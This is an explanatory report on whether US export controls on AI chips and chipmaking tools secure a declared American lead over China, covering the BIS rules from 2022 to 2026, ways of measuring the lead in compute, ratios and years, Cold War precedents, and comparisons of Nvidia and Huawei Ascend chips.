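# Measuring whether export controls secure a declared technology lead in advanced chips

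## What lead does the United States claim in advanced chips, and what do its export controls restrict?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's supply of AI chips (the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models) and of the machines that make such chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Two administrations have justified them in much the same way, by stating publicly that the United States is ahead in this technology and intends to stay ahead. In this report, "the declared lead" refers to that public statement.

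Most of the rules require a seller to get a licence from BIS before shipping a controlled item. BIS reviews each application under a published policy. "Presumption of denial" means BIS will normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" means it has no default answer. By changing the policy, BIS can open or close a market without changing the list of controlled items.

### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its processors but owns no factory to make them. The same is true of its American rival AMD and of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative. All three need specialised design software, and two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, sell much of the world's supply.

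The design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, and etches and deposits material. The projection step, called lithography, largely determines how fine the circuits can be. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the finest patterns. TSMC of Taiwan uses those machines at scale and makes Nvidia's leading chips. SMIC, the most advanced Chinese foundry, has had to work without them because the Dutch government has not let ASML ship them to China.

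Next the foundry cuts the wafer into dies, rectangles that each carry one copy of the circuit. AI dies are very large by industry standards, so a wafer has room for only about sixty the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, and some of those will not work. The share that work is called the yield, and a foundry with a poor yield gets only a handful of good dies from each wafer.

A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory dies on top of one another right beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. The Chinese challenger is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). In the last step, packaging, TSMC or a specialist assembly firm joins the processor dies and the memory stacks on a common base. The finished chips go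 into data-centre servers, which customers in other countries can use over a network.

Few companies can do any one of these steps at the highest level, so a government can cut off supply at each step. Most of these companies are not American, so the United States reaches them partly by persuading their governments to adopt similar controls and partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC uses American equipment, so a chip it makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a licence from BIS.

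Some steps are easier to police than others. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that controls on chipmaking machines have a fair chance of working because the machines ship in small lots, weigh a great deal and are hard to install and maintain. Chips are made by the million and are easy to hide, and design software can cross a border unnoticed. Foundries may not know whom they are working for. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make some 2 million dies for its Ascend 910 processors, and according to CSIS, TSMC stopped production for those companies as soon as it found out.

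### What officials have declared

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest early statement of the aim on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first of the export controls. In a speech to a technology conference, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had until then followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". A generation here is roughly one step in chipmaking technology, which the industry takes every two or three years. For advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

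On a sliding scale, the limit rises as American technology improves, so China can always buy the best technology of a few years ago. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the limit can stay fixed while American technology advances. Sullivan also drew a lesson from that year's sanctions on Russia, arguing that export controls could not only prevent harm but also hurt an adversary and weaken its forces over time.

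The second Trump administration kept the claim and widened it. In July 2025 *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) described the country as "the global leader on data center construction, computing hardware performance, and models", and called for turning that advantage into "an enduring global alliance". The plan calls for denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power and for exporting the whole American "stack", from hardware to applications, to every country willing to join the alliance. These two aims are in tension. The plan's reason for exporting is that failing to meet these countries' demand would be an "unforced error" and would send customers to America's rivals. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, read the plan as a shift in emphasis from relying heavily on chip restrictions to promoting American technology abroad.

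Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, argue that the lead consists of the world's reliance on American chips, because foreign sales fund research and keep American companies at the centre of the supply chain. They say shutting China out weakens that lead because American firms lose a market and Chinese firms gain a strong incentive to build a replacement. The Internet Governance Project largely shares this view.

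Something of that thinking has since entered the official language. In January 2026 BIS cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" in a rule that made it easier to sell chips to China. It added that the conditions on those sales should keep the buyer's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States in a way that would harm national security. That is a much lower bar than Sullivan's. Announcing its newest rule in November, BIS (2026) called the United States "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology" and committed it to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. ("Super intelligence" is simply the administration's word for AI: the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records an executive order of 29 September that replaced the older term.)

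Sullivan was talking about the size of a gap, but the later statements mostly assert first place, which a country can hold by any margin.

They are also vague about whose lead it is. In early December 2026, the president and business leaders broke ground on an expansion of TSMC's Arizona site, an event the White House announced in *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). The dominance in that title depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer. The Action Plan is more exact, crediting "America and its close allies" with near-monopolies on many parts of the chipmaking process.

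### What the rules restrict

The United States has expanded its export controls through amendments, with some reversals. The controls restrict finished chips, chipmaking equipment, memory, and access to computing power owned by others.

| Date | Measure | Acts mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China | Chips, equipment |
| October 2023 | New technical limits, more countries, more Chinese chip designers on the blacklist | Chips, equipment |
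| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and on further tools | Memory, equipment |
| January 2025 | Due diligence rule for foundries; worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS declined to enforce from May | Chips |
| April to July 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, then a reversal | Chips |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200; BIS writes the rule in January 2026 | Chips |
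| November 2026 | Interim final rule on remote access, five diversion-risk countries and foundries | Access, chips |

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the first rule, of 7 October 2022, as covering advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, chipmaking items and work on supercomputers. CSIS lists three goals behind the rule: to cut China off from high-end chips, to keep it from designing and making its own, and to keep it from building chipmaking machines out of Western components.

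The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it was fast both at processing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that were slower only at exchanging data. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers processed, and on a measure of performance for a given area of silicon. The same package covered more countries. It also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Foundries anywhere then needed a licence to supply those entities with chips.

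Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay within the new limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it told Nvidia it would grant licences.

The larger reversal came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, and that the government would collect a 25% fee. The decision appeared to settle a debate over whether American firms should keep their lead by selling chips to China or by withholding them, according to *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (Reuters, 2025). The approval excluded Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation and its successor Rubin (Fortune, 2025). Officials regarded this as a compromise. They feared that selling China nothing would help Huawei sell its own chips there, according to a person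 familiar with the matter cited in the version of the Reuters story carried by ARY News.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law on 15 January. It moved applications for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls inside both limits. The conditions are unusually specific:

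- An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test samples from each shipment.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

The last condition comes closer than any of the speeches to quantifying the lead, though it applies to each product separately and doesn't count chips from any other source. Oddly, the rule lets a company in China apply for H200s under the lenient policy, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for that company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia.

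Controls on chipmaking equipment aim to limit China's ability to make its own chips, so their effect takes years to appear, if it appears at all. In its December 2024 rule, BIS said it meant to "impair the capability" of certain countries and entities to produce the most advanced chips. When BIS tightened the equipment rules in October 2023, it also issued a temporary licence. The National Law Review described this as giving toolmakers in the United States and allied countries time to find suppliers outside the arms-embargoed countries, which include China. The White House acknowledged in the Action Plan that the United States and its allies restrict exports of the major machines but not of many sub-systems inside them, and it proposed new controls to fill that gap.

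High-bandwidth memory (HBM) came under control later than the rest, when a rule that BIS (2024) put into effect on 2 December 2024 added certain types of it to the list. Controlling memory shipped by itself hurts a company such as Huawei, which can get processor dies from SMIC but has depended on foreign suppliers for the memory stacks that go beside them. It has little effect on Nvidia, whose chips leave the packaging plant with the memory already attached.

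Until November 2026 the controls covered the chips but not remote access to them. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the best Nvidia chips, and guidance issued by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 31 May 2026 confirmed that this requirement covers its subsidiaries wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But the same company could rent time on those chips from a data centre in Southeast Asia, because only data crossed a border.

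The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is the fullest public account so far and distinguishes several changes.

The main control requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them, a small cluster by current standards. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid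 the requirement by spreading a customer over several sites. Chips supplied for another purpose also need a licence if they are later switched to this use. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The second change requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there legally may end up with buyers the rules forbid. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The timing did not look accidental. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former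 head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The third change tightens the duties of foundries and packaging firms. To address the shell-company problem, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires these firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can establish otherwise. They have fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is not on an approved list, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

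BIS also used the rule to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 scheme that would have sorted the world into tiers for chip purchases. Some details of the new controls are not yet final. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identified the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as points for companies to contest.

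## What would have to be true for the claim to hold?

"Export controls secure our lead in advanced chips" contains three claims: that the United States is ahead of China, that it will stay ahead, and that the controls keep it there. One can be true while another is false. The United States could be well ahead in 2026 and behind by 2035. It could stay ahead for decades because TSMC is good at making chips and American companies spend more on data centres, with the controls adding little.

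Something like this may have happened with the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment since declassified, found that the United States led in every field of general-purpose digital computing and that the lead would probably grow. Western governments were restricting sales of computer technology to the Soviet bloc at the time. Yet the agency's long list of reasons for the Soviet lag doesn't include export controls and is almost entirely domestic: rigid central planning, secrecy that kept engineers from learning of one another's work, production quotas that put quantity ahead of quality, and managers with no incentive to take risks. The agency did think that a complete factory or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while, so it presumably thought that withholding them helped, but the assessment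 doesn't estimate how much.

### What has to be settled in advance

Checking whether the United States is ahead requires first specifying the quantity, unit, date, threshold and comparison. Anyone who chooses these after seeing the figures can usually make the claim hold.

The choice of quantity does the most to decide the answer. "Compute" here means computing capacity for AI, counted in operations per second.

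| Quantity | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | The best chip each side has | How many of them it can get |
| Chips made | Factory output | Imports, legal or smuggled |
| Compute owned | All the AI chips in a country | Chips its companies rent abroad |
| Compute used | Whatever a country's companies run, wherever the chips are | Little in principle, but outsiders can't see most of it |
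| Largest single site | The most compute in one place | Everything spread over smaller sites |
| Model ability | Test results of the best AI models | Whether chips or better software produced them |

A company that rents chips uses compute it does not own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates smuggling by counting chips and servers that physically enter China, so its figure leaves out cloud computing that Chinese customers use elsewhere. Chips that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia therefore count toward Malaysia's total.

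Some of these quantities have also moved in opposite directions. Amit Kumar of the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru and Satya Sahu of the consultancy The Asia Group concluded in *From Chips to LLMs* (2026) that the gap in chips had widened while the gap in models had narrowed. They say that whether the controls worked depends on the objectives and metrics one starts from.

The date of a comparison matters because the hardware changes quickly. In an analysis written before Huawei's 2026 chips came out, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) rated the best American chip about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and, based on the two companies' published plans, expected the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027. In 2026 Kumar and Sahu put Nvidia's Blackwell at roughly three times Huawei's Ascend 950. The gap may have narrowed, or the two analyses may have compared different chips or different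 kinds of arithmetic. Unless those terms were fixed beforehand, the change from five to three is not evidence that the gap narrowed.

Sullivan's aim sets no threshold for success. BIS's January 2026 condition comes close to setting one at a ratio of one to one, so a sevenfold lead could shrink to a twofold lead without breaching it. One bill in Congress would require an official assessment, but none of the official statements quoted earlier specifies how small a lead would mean the policy had failed.

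The comparison has to specify which countries are on each side, because the result for chip production is very different for the United States alone than for the United States and its allies together. Showing that the controls are responsible for the lead requires a second comparison, with a world in which the United States never imposed them. Nobody can observe that world, so any figure for it is an estimate.

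The claim that the lead will last needs an end date and a level below which the lead counts as lost. Forecasters specify these better than officials do. Epoch AI judged that Huawei will not close the gap this decade even if it delivers everything on its roadmap and Chinese memory makers meet their expansion targets. Readers will be able to check that forecast in 2030. Part of Epoch's reasoning concerns LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for stacking layers of active circuitry, which should reach an Ascend chip only in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic two years earlier, on a far finer process.

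### The CSIS argument about success metrics

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, criticizes the missing terms most fully. Harithas argued that without "well-defined success metrics", analysts fall into "legibility theater", measuring what they can easily count instead of what matters. He argued that this lack of metrics also leads to "analytical whiplash", in which commentators praise the controls one month and condemn them the next.

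Harithas wanted to measure the lead mainly in compute. He forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, but he thought this threefold advantage mattered less than whether China could gather enough chips in one place for at least one of its laboratories to match the Americans. He thought it already could. The largest American training runs then used about 100,000 chips, and he expected that China could assemble that many and possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. He expected China's smaller national total to hold it back only later, when training one leading model takes millions of chips.

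His test is good because it can fail, but it is hard to apply, since the largest cluster is easier to hide than a national total. Harithas himself expected China to hide big clusters, for instance in industrial sites such as aluminium smelters that already draw enormous amounts of power. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is useful evidence about one site full of Chinese chips, but it can't rule out a larger cluster elsewhere, or one that runs on smuggled Nvidia hardware, or a training run spread over several data centres, which CSIS says China has reportedly begun to attempt.

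National totals also matter more than Harithas allowed if the aim goes beyond training one excellent model. A country needs chips to run models for its hospitals, factories and army, and Kumar and Sahu list the mass availability of chips among the main limits on the spread of China's DeepSeek models. The quantity to measure therefore depends on the purpose of the lead, and officials have stated several purposes.

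### Turning a ratio into years

People state a lead as a ratio ("seven times as much compute") or as a time ("two years ahead"). The time, or lag, is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's compute and has been multiplying its own by *g* each year. *T* years ago it had its present total divided by *g* to the power *T*. The follower's present total is the leader's divided by *R*. The two are equal when *g* to the power *T* equals *R*, and taking natural logarithms gives:

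**lag = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)**

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, which is roughly a sevenfold gap. China's lag is then about 2.1 years if capacity grows 2.5 times a year (ln 7 / ln 2.5), or about 1.6 years if it grows 3.3 times a year (ln 7 / ln 3.3).

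Both growth factors come from Epoch AI. The lower one is for the capacity added each quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The higher one is for total available capacity, which has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A gap in accumulated chips is a gap in total capacity, so the lag depends on how fast the total grows. However, the 3.3 average includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year, and a lag of under two years depends only on growth in the past two years. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity tripled, which would make the lag 1.8 years. These are also growth rates for the whole world, and they apply to America only if its share has held steady.

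A mismatch can cause a larger error than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) split the growth of the leading systems, about 2.5 times a year, into 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. CFR's fivefold gap was in performance per chip, so the lag should be calculated with 1.6, which gives 3.4 years. Using 2.5 instead would give 1.8 years and understate the lead by almost half.

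Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. Horinger's 7% corresponds to a fourteenfold gap.

| Quantity | Ratio | Yearly growth factor | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the best chip | 5 | 1.6 | 3.4 years |
| Compute accumulated since 2022 | 7 | 3.3 | 1.6 years |
| Largest single site, against Horinger | 14 | 3.3 | 2.2 years |

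The smallest ratio gives the longest lag, because chips improve more slowly than companies pile them up.

Where a dated record exists, it is better to look up the lag in time than to calculate it by assuming steady growth. Epoch AI's list of record holders gives Colossus 1 the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024, so a site of that size in December 2026 is about two and a quarter years behind. Analysts usually give gaps in model ability directly in time, because ability has no natural ratio. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published in June, reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones.

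Even when a lead is measured in compute, its length in years can depend on which kind of compute is counted. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times. A sevenfold gap would be a lead of 2.0 years at the growth rate of raw compute and 1.3 years at that of agent capacity, and the gap need not be sevenfold in both.

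Counting errors affect a lag less than a ratio. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. At an annual growth factor of 2.5, an error of that size in the ratio changes the lag by only about five months.

A steady lag is compatible with a fast-growing gap in absolute terms. In this invented example, both countries multiply their compute by 2.5 every year:

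| Year | Leader (millions of chips) | Follower (millions of chips) | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 7 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 6.3 | 7 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 109.4 | 15.6 | 7 | 93.8 |

An official could truthfully say that America's margin over China had grown more than fifteenfold in three years, even though China is still 2.1 years behind, as it was at the start.

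The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. It equals the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level only if the follower now grows as fast as the leader did. A follower that grows 1.5-fold a year will need 4.8 years to cover a sevenfold gap, and one that grows fourfold a year will need 1.4. Changes in the general pace also distort the figure. If growth in construction slowed to 1.5-fold a year in both countries and stayed there, the ratio would remain at seven, but the lead would lengthen from 2.1 years to 4.8. A threshold in years should therefore be accompanied by a ratio.

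### How Cold War analysts measured the Soviet lag

American analysts attempted much the same measurement in the 1980s, when *Balancing the National Interest*, a National Academies panel report, declared that the West's technology lead was vital to its security and had to be maintained. The CIA measured the lead in years by comparing the dates when an American civilian product and the Soviet product that did the same job were first delivered. By that method the Soviets were four to six years behind in microprocessors and three to five in semiconductor memory. First delivery ignores volume, though, and the CIA suspected that Soviet factories made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the more than 60 million that non-Communist companies shipped in 1983. It thought that including volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead. A public paper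 of September 1985, which the CIA's Robert Gates mailed out with a covering note now filed as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), gave the same estimate of four to six years for microelectronics but said the lead had been ten to twelve years a decade earlier. The CIA's secret assessment, only six months older, projected that the Soviets would fall further behind through the rest of the decade. Other estimates of the lag were longer. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* cited Western experts who put it at five to ten years or more in information technology. *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* (Markoff, 1988), in the *New York Times*, reported on a National Research Council study that found the Communist countries as much as five to ten years behind in most fields of computing. The analysts agreed that the West was ahead but disagreed about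 how far, and even about whether the lead was growing or shrinking, partly because they were measuring different things.

### Effort and result

Governments can report what they have done much more easily than what they have achieved. Kumar and Sahu list some recent examples: nearly $420 million in BIS penalties over twelve months, a US indictment in March 2026 over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers, and raids by Taiwanese prosecutors on twelve locations that May. These all measure effort, whereas a measure of results would be how much compute China has, what it paid for it, or how long it waited to get it.

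The number of rules is the weakest measure of effort, because the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales would count the same as one that blocked them. The number of refused licences is not much better, because it can fall either when BIS becomes more lenient or when companies learn which applications are hopeless and stop submitting them.

Seizures depend on both the number of smuggling attempts and the share that officers catch, so a rise in seizures doesn't show that fewer chips are getting through. Suppose officers seize 100 shipments one year and 200 the next. If smugglers made 1,000 attempts each year, officers doubled their success rate, and the number of shipments that got through fell from 900 to 800. If smugglers instead made 2,000 attempts in the second year, officers caught the same share as before, and the number that got through rose from 900 to 1,800. The seizure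 figures are the same in both cases, so only an independent estimate of the attempts, or of what arrived in China, can distinguish them.

The US Customs Service ran into this problem with Operation Exodus, its 1980s campaign against unlicensed exports. Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in fiscal 1981 to 122,606 in 1985, faster than high-technology exports grew. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* accepted this as a real improvement in compliance, much of it among small exporters who had not known they needed a licence. The panel could not say whether the campaign had reduced deliberate diversion.

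Even the target country's own figures can be ambiguous. French intelligence obtained Soviet documents showing that Moscow's collectors filled about a third of their shopping list of Western technology each year. The paper that Gates circulated cited this as strong evidence that Western controls and counterintelligence had some effect. But the list was growing by about 15% a year, so the collectors were obtaining more each year, and the same paper cited that growth as a sign that they were doing better. The National Academies panel also noted that about 70% of the targeted items the Soviets obtained were under some form of Western control. That share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, even though the controls were looser in the earlier period.

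The prices the Soviets paid were more informative. Intelligence sources estimated that they paid at least twice the market rate for technology they bought illegally, an outcome that enforcement could plausibly have caused. From this thin evidence, the panel surmised that the controls raised costs and hindered purchases but rarely stopped a determined, well-funded buyer completely.

In 1985, the Defense Department tried to put a dollar value on refusing export licences. Its experts picked 79 important cases from about 2,000 applications, most of them refused, and calculated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union between $500 million and $1 billion a year. The National Academies panel objected that the study treated every refusal as a successful denial, without checking whether the Soviets got the technology another way or could have used it. The panel asked the department for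 the data behind the estimates but did not receive them.

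## How can different chips be compared on one scale?

Analysts convert every chip into a common unit of compute before adding up totals, because unit sales hide large differences in performance. Nvidia's B300 does more than twenty times as much arithmetic per second as its H20, but each counts as one chip in a table of unit sales. Including Huawei's Ascend chips makes such a table even harder to interpret. BIS writes its rules in terms of total processing performance (TPP), and most independent estimates use the H100-equivalent (H100e).

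### From operations to H100-equivalents

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores the numbers it works on. Developers once trained AI models mostly with 16-bit numbers, but many calculations work with 8 bits or even 4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can usually process about twice as many per second each time their length halves. A manufacturer can therefore double a chip's advertised speed by quoting the figure for numbers half as long.

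TPP corrects for differences in bit length by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16 bits and 1,979 trillion in 8 bits, so its TPP is nearly the same in both formats, at 15,824 and 15,832. Dividing another chip's TPP by the H100's gives its value in H100e.

| Chip | Bits | Trillion operations per second | TPP | H100e |
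|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 16 | 800 | 12,800 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | about 5,000 | about 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 3.4 |

The B300 is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic, so its value on a common scale depends on the number format used for the comparison. Two analysts who agree on how many B300s a company owns could therefore differ by more than a third on how much compute it has. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the B300 has about five times the raw compute of an Ascend 950 in equivalent formats, and the 8-bit speed used here is derived from that estimate.

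The definition of H100e matters when combining published estimates, even from the same organisation. Epoch AI's chip-smuggling study, *Diversion and resale* (2026), defines H100e by 8-bit operations. In its report on Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI describes converting TPP to H100e, but specifies in a footnote that it divides each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The two methods give the same result for most chips, because multiplying both speeds by eight doesn't change their ratio. The results differ for the B300 if its TPP figure comes from its 4-bit speed.

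Both studies use "dense" speeds, which assume that the chip performs every calculation. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which count operations the chip can skip and can be twice as high. Comparing one company's sparse speed with another's dense speed can therefore double the apparent gap.

Huawei's ratings are harder to establish. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) found 16-bit figures for the Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, which would make it equivalent to 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100. For the 910C, they found 16-bit figures of 780 and 800 trillion but no published 8-bit rating, so they assumed it was double the 16-bit one. Epoch's Huawei report uses the 16-bit rating directly and arrives at much the same value.

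The choice of number format can reverse the order of Huawei's own chips. The 950 of 2026 has a lower TPP than the 910C of 2025. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations analysis quoted earlier, took this as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity. But the 910C has no native support for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers, which developers increasingly use. On a 4-bit model, the 950 can reach 2,000 trillion operations a second, while the 910C would have to use a longer format and reach at most about 1,600 trillion.

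Future comparisons will depend even more on the numerical precision at which speed is measured. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Huawei aims, in its updated roadmap, for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly by redesigning its chips for low-precision arithmetic. An analyst who tracks 16-bit speed will probably see a smaller gain than one who tracks 4-bit speed.

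### A quarter of the chips, under 4% of the compute

Epoch's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million AI chips. Huawei's output is about a quarter of Nvidia's by count, but only 3.8% when converted to H100 equivalents (880,000 against 23 million).

Epoch estimates Huawei's output from the memory it thinks the company can obtain, arriving at about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 older 910Cs. Using the table above, the 950s come to roughly 540,000 H100e at 0.5 each, and the 910Cs add about 340,000 at 0.8 each. The average Ascend is equivalent to 0.59 of an H100. The average Nvidia chip is equivalent to 3.9, which is more than a B300 because Nvidia's output also includes some of its newer Rubin chips. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, with more than six times the compute per chip on average, so its total compute is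 roughly 25 times Huawei's.

The choice of unit affects this result much less than it affects the comparison of single chips. If the 4-bit format had inflated Nvidia's total by a third, Huawei's share would rise from 3.8% to about 5%. Measured by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, Huawei's 1.5 million chips are worth about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's output on Epoch's figures. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Epoch puts Huawei's share of compute no higher than 6%. The share reaches 25% only when chips are counted by unit, which treats a B300 and an Ascend 950 as equals.

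### How far behind is the Ascend 950?

The 950 comes in two versions, and the 950DT, with the faster memory, is the closer match for the B300. How far behind it is depends on the measure:

| Measure | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 13,500 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 6.75 times |
| 8-bit operations per second | about 5,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion | about 5 times |
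| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 times |
| 4-bit operations per second per dollar | 0.34 trillion | 0.10 trillion | about 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | none |
| Training speed (modelled) | | | 8 to 10 times |
| Inference speed (modelled) | | | 2.9 to 3.3 times |
| Energy per unit of text generated (modelled) | | | about none |

The per-dollar figures assume prices of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, but Epoch AI says there is no authoritative price for the Huawei chip. The tie in the table on bandwidth per dollar depends on that assumed $20,000. If Huawei charged $30,000, Nvidia would lead by half in bandwidth per dollar, and its advantage in 4-bit arithmetic per dollar would grow to about five times. If Huawei charged $15,000, it would lead by a third in bandwidth per dollar.

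Nvidia's profit margin also distorts comparisons at market prices. You et al. estimate that the B200, the B300's predecessor, costs only about $6,000 to produce. If the B300's costs are even roughly similar, Nvidia could immediately widen its advantage per dollar by cutting its price. Price differences matter to buyers, but they are poor evidence of how far apart the chips are in technology.

The modelled rows come from Cunningham. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal values, which takes enormous amounts of arithmetic and constant communication among thousands of chips. Inference means running the finished model. To generate each piece of text, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic does. Huawei's chips do better at inference than at training because their disadvantage is smallest in bandwidth.

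Cunningham was testing a claim by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek's allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators was equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham judged four to one a reasonable planning ratio for inference on software tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips, but thought it greatly overstated their performance in training the most advanced models. These are engineering estimates, and nobody has published a side-by-side measurement of the two chips on such a training run. The 6.75 figure and the four-to-one ratio are both defensible, but they measure different things.

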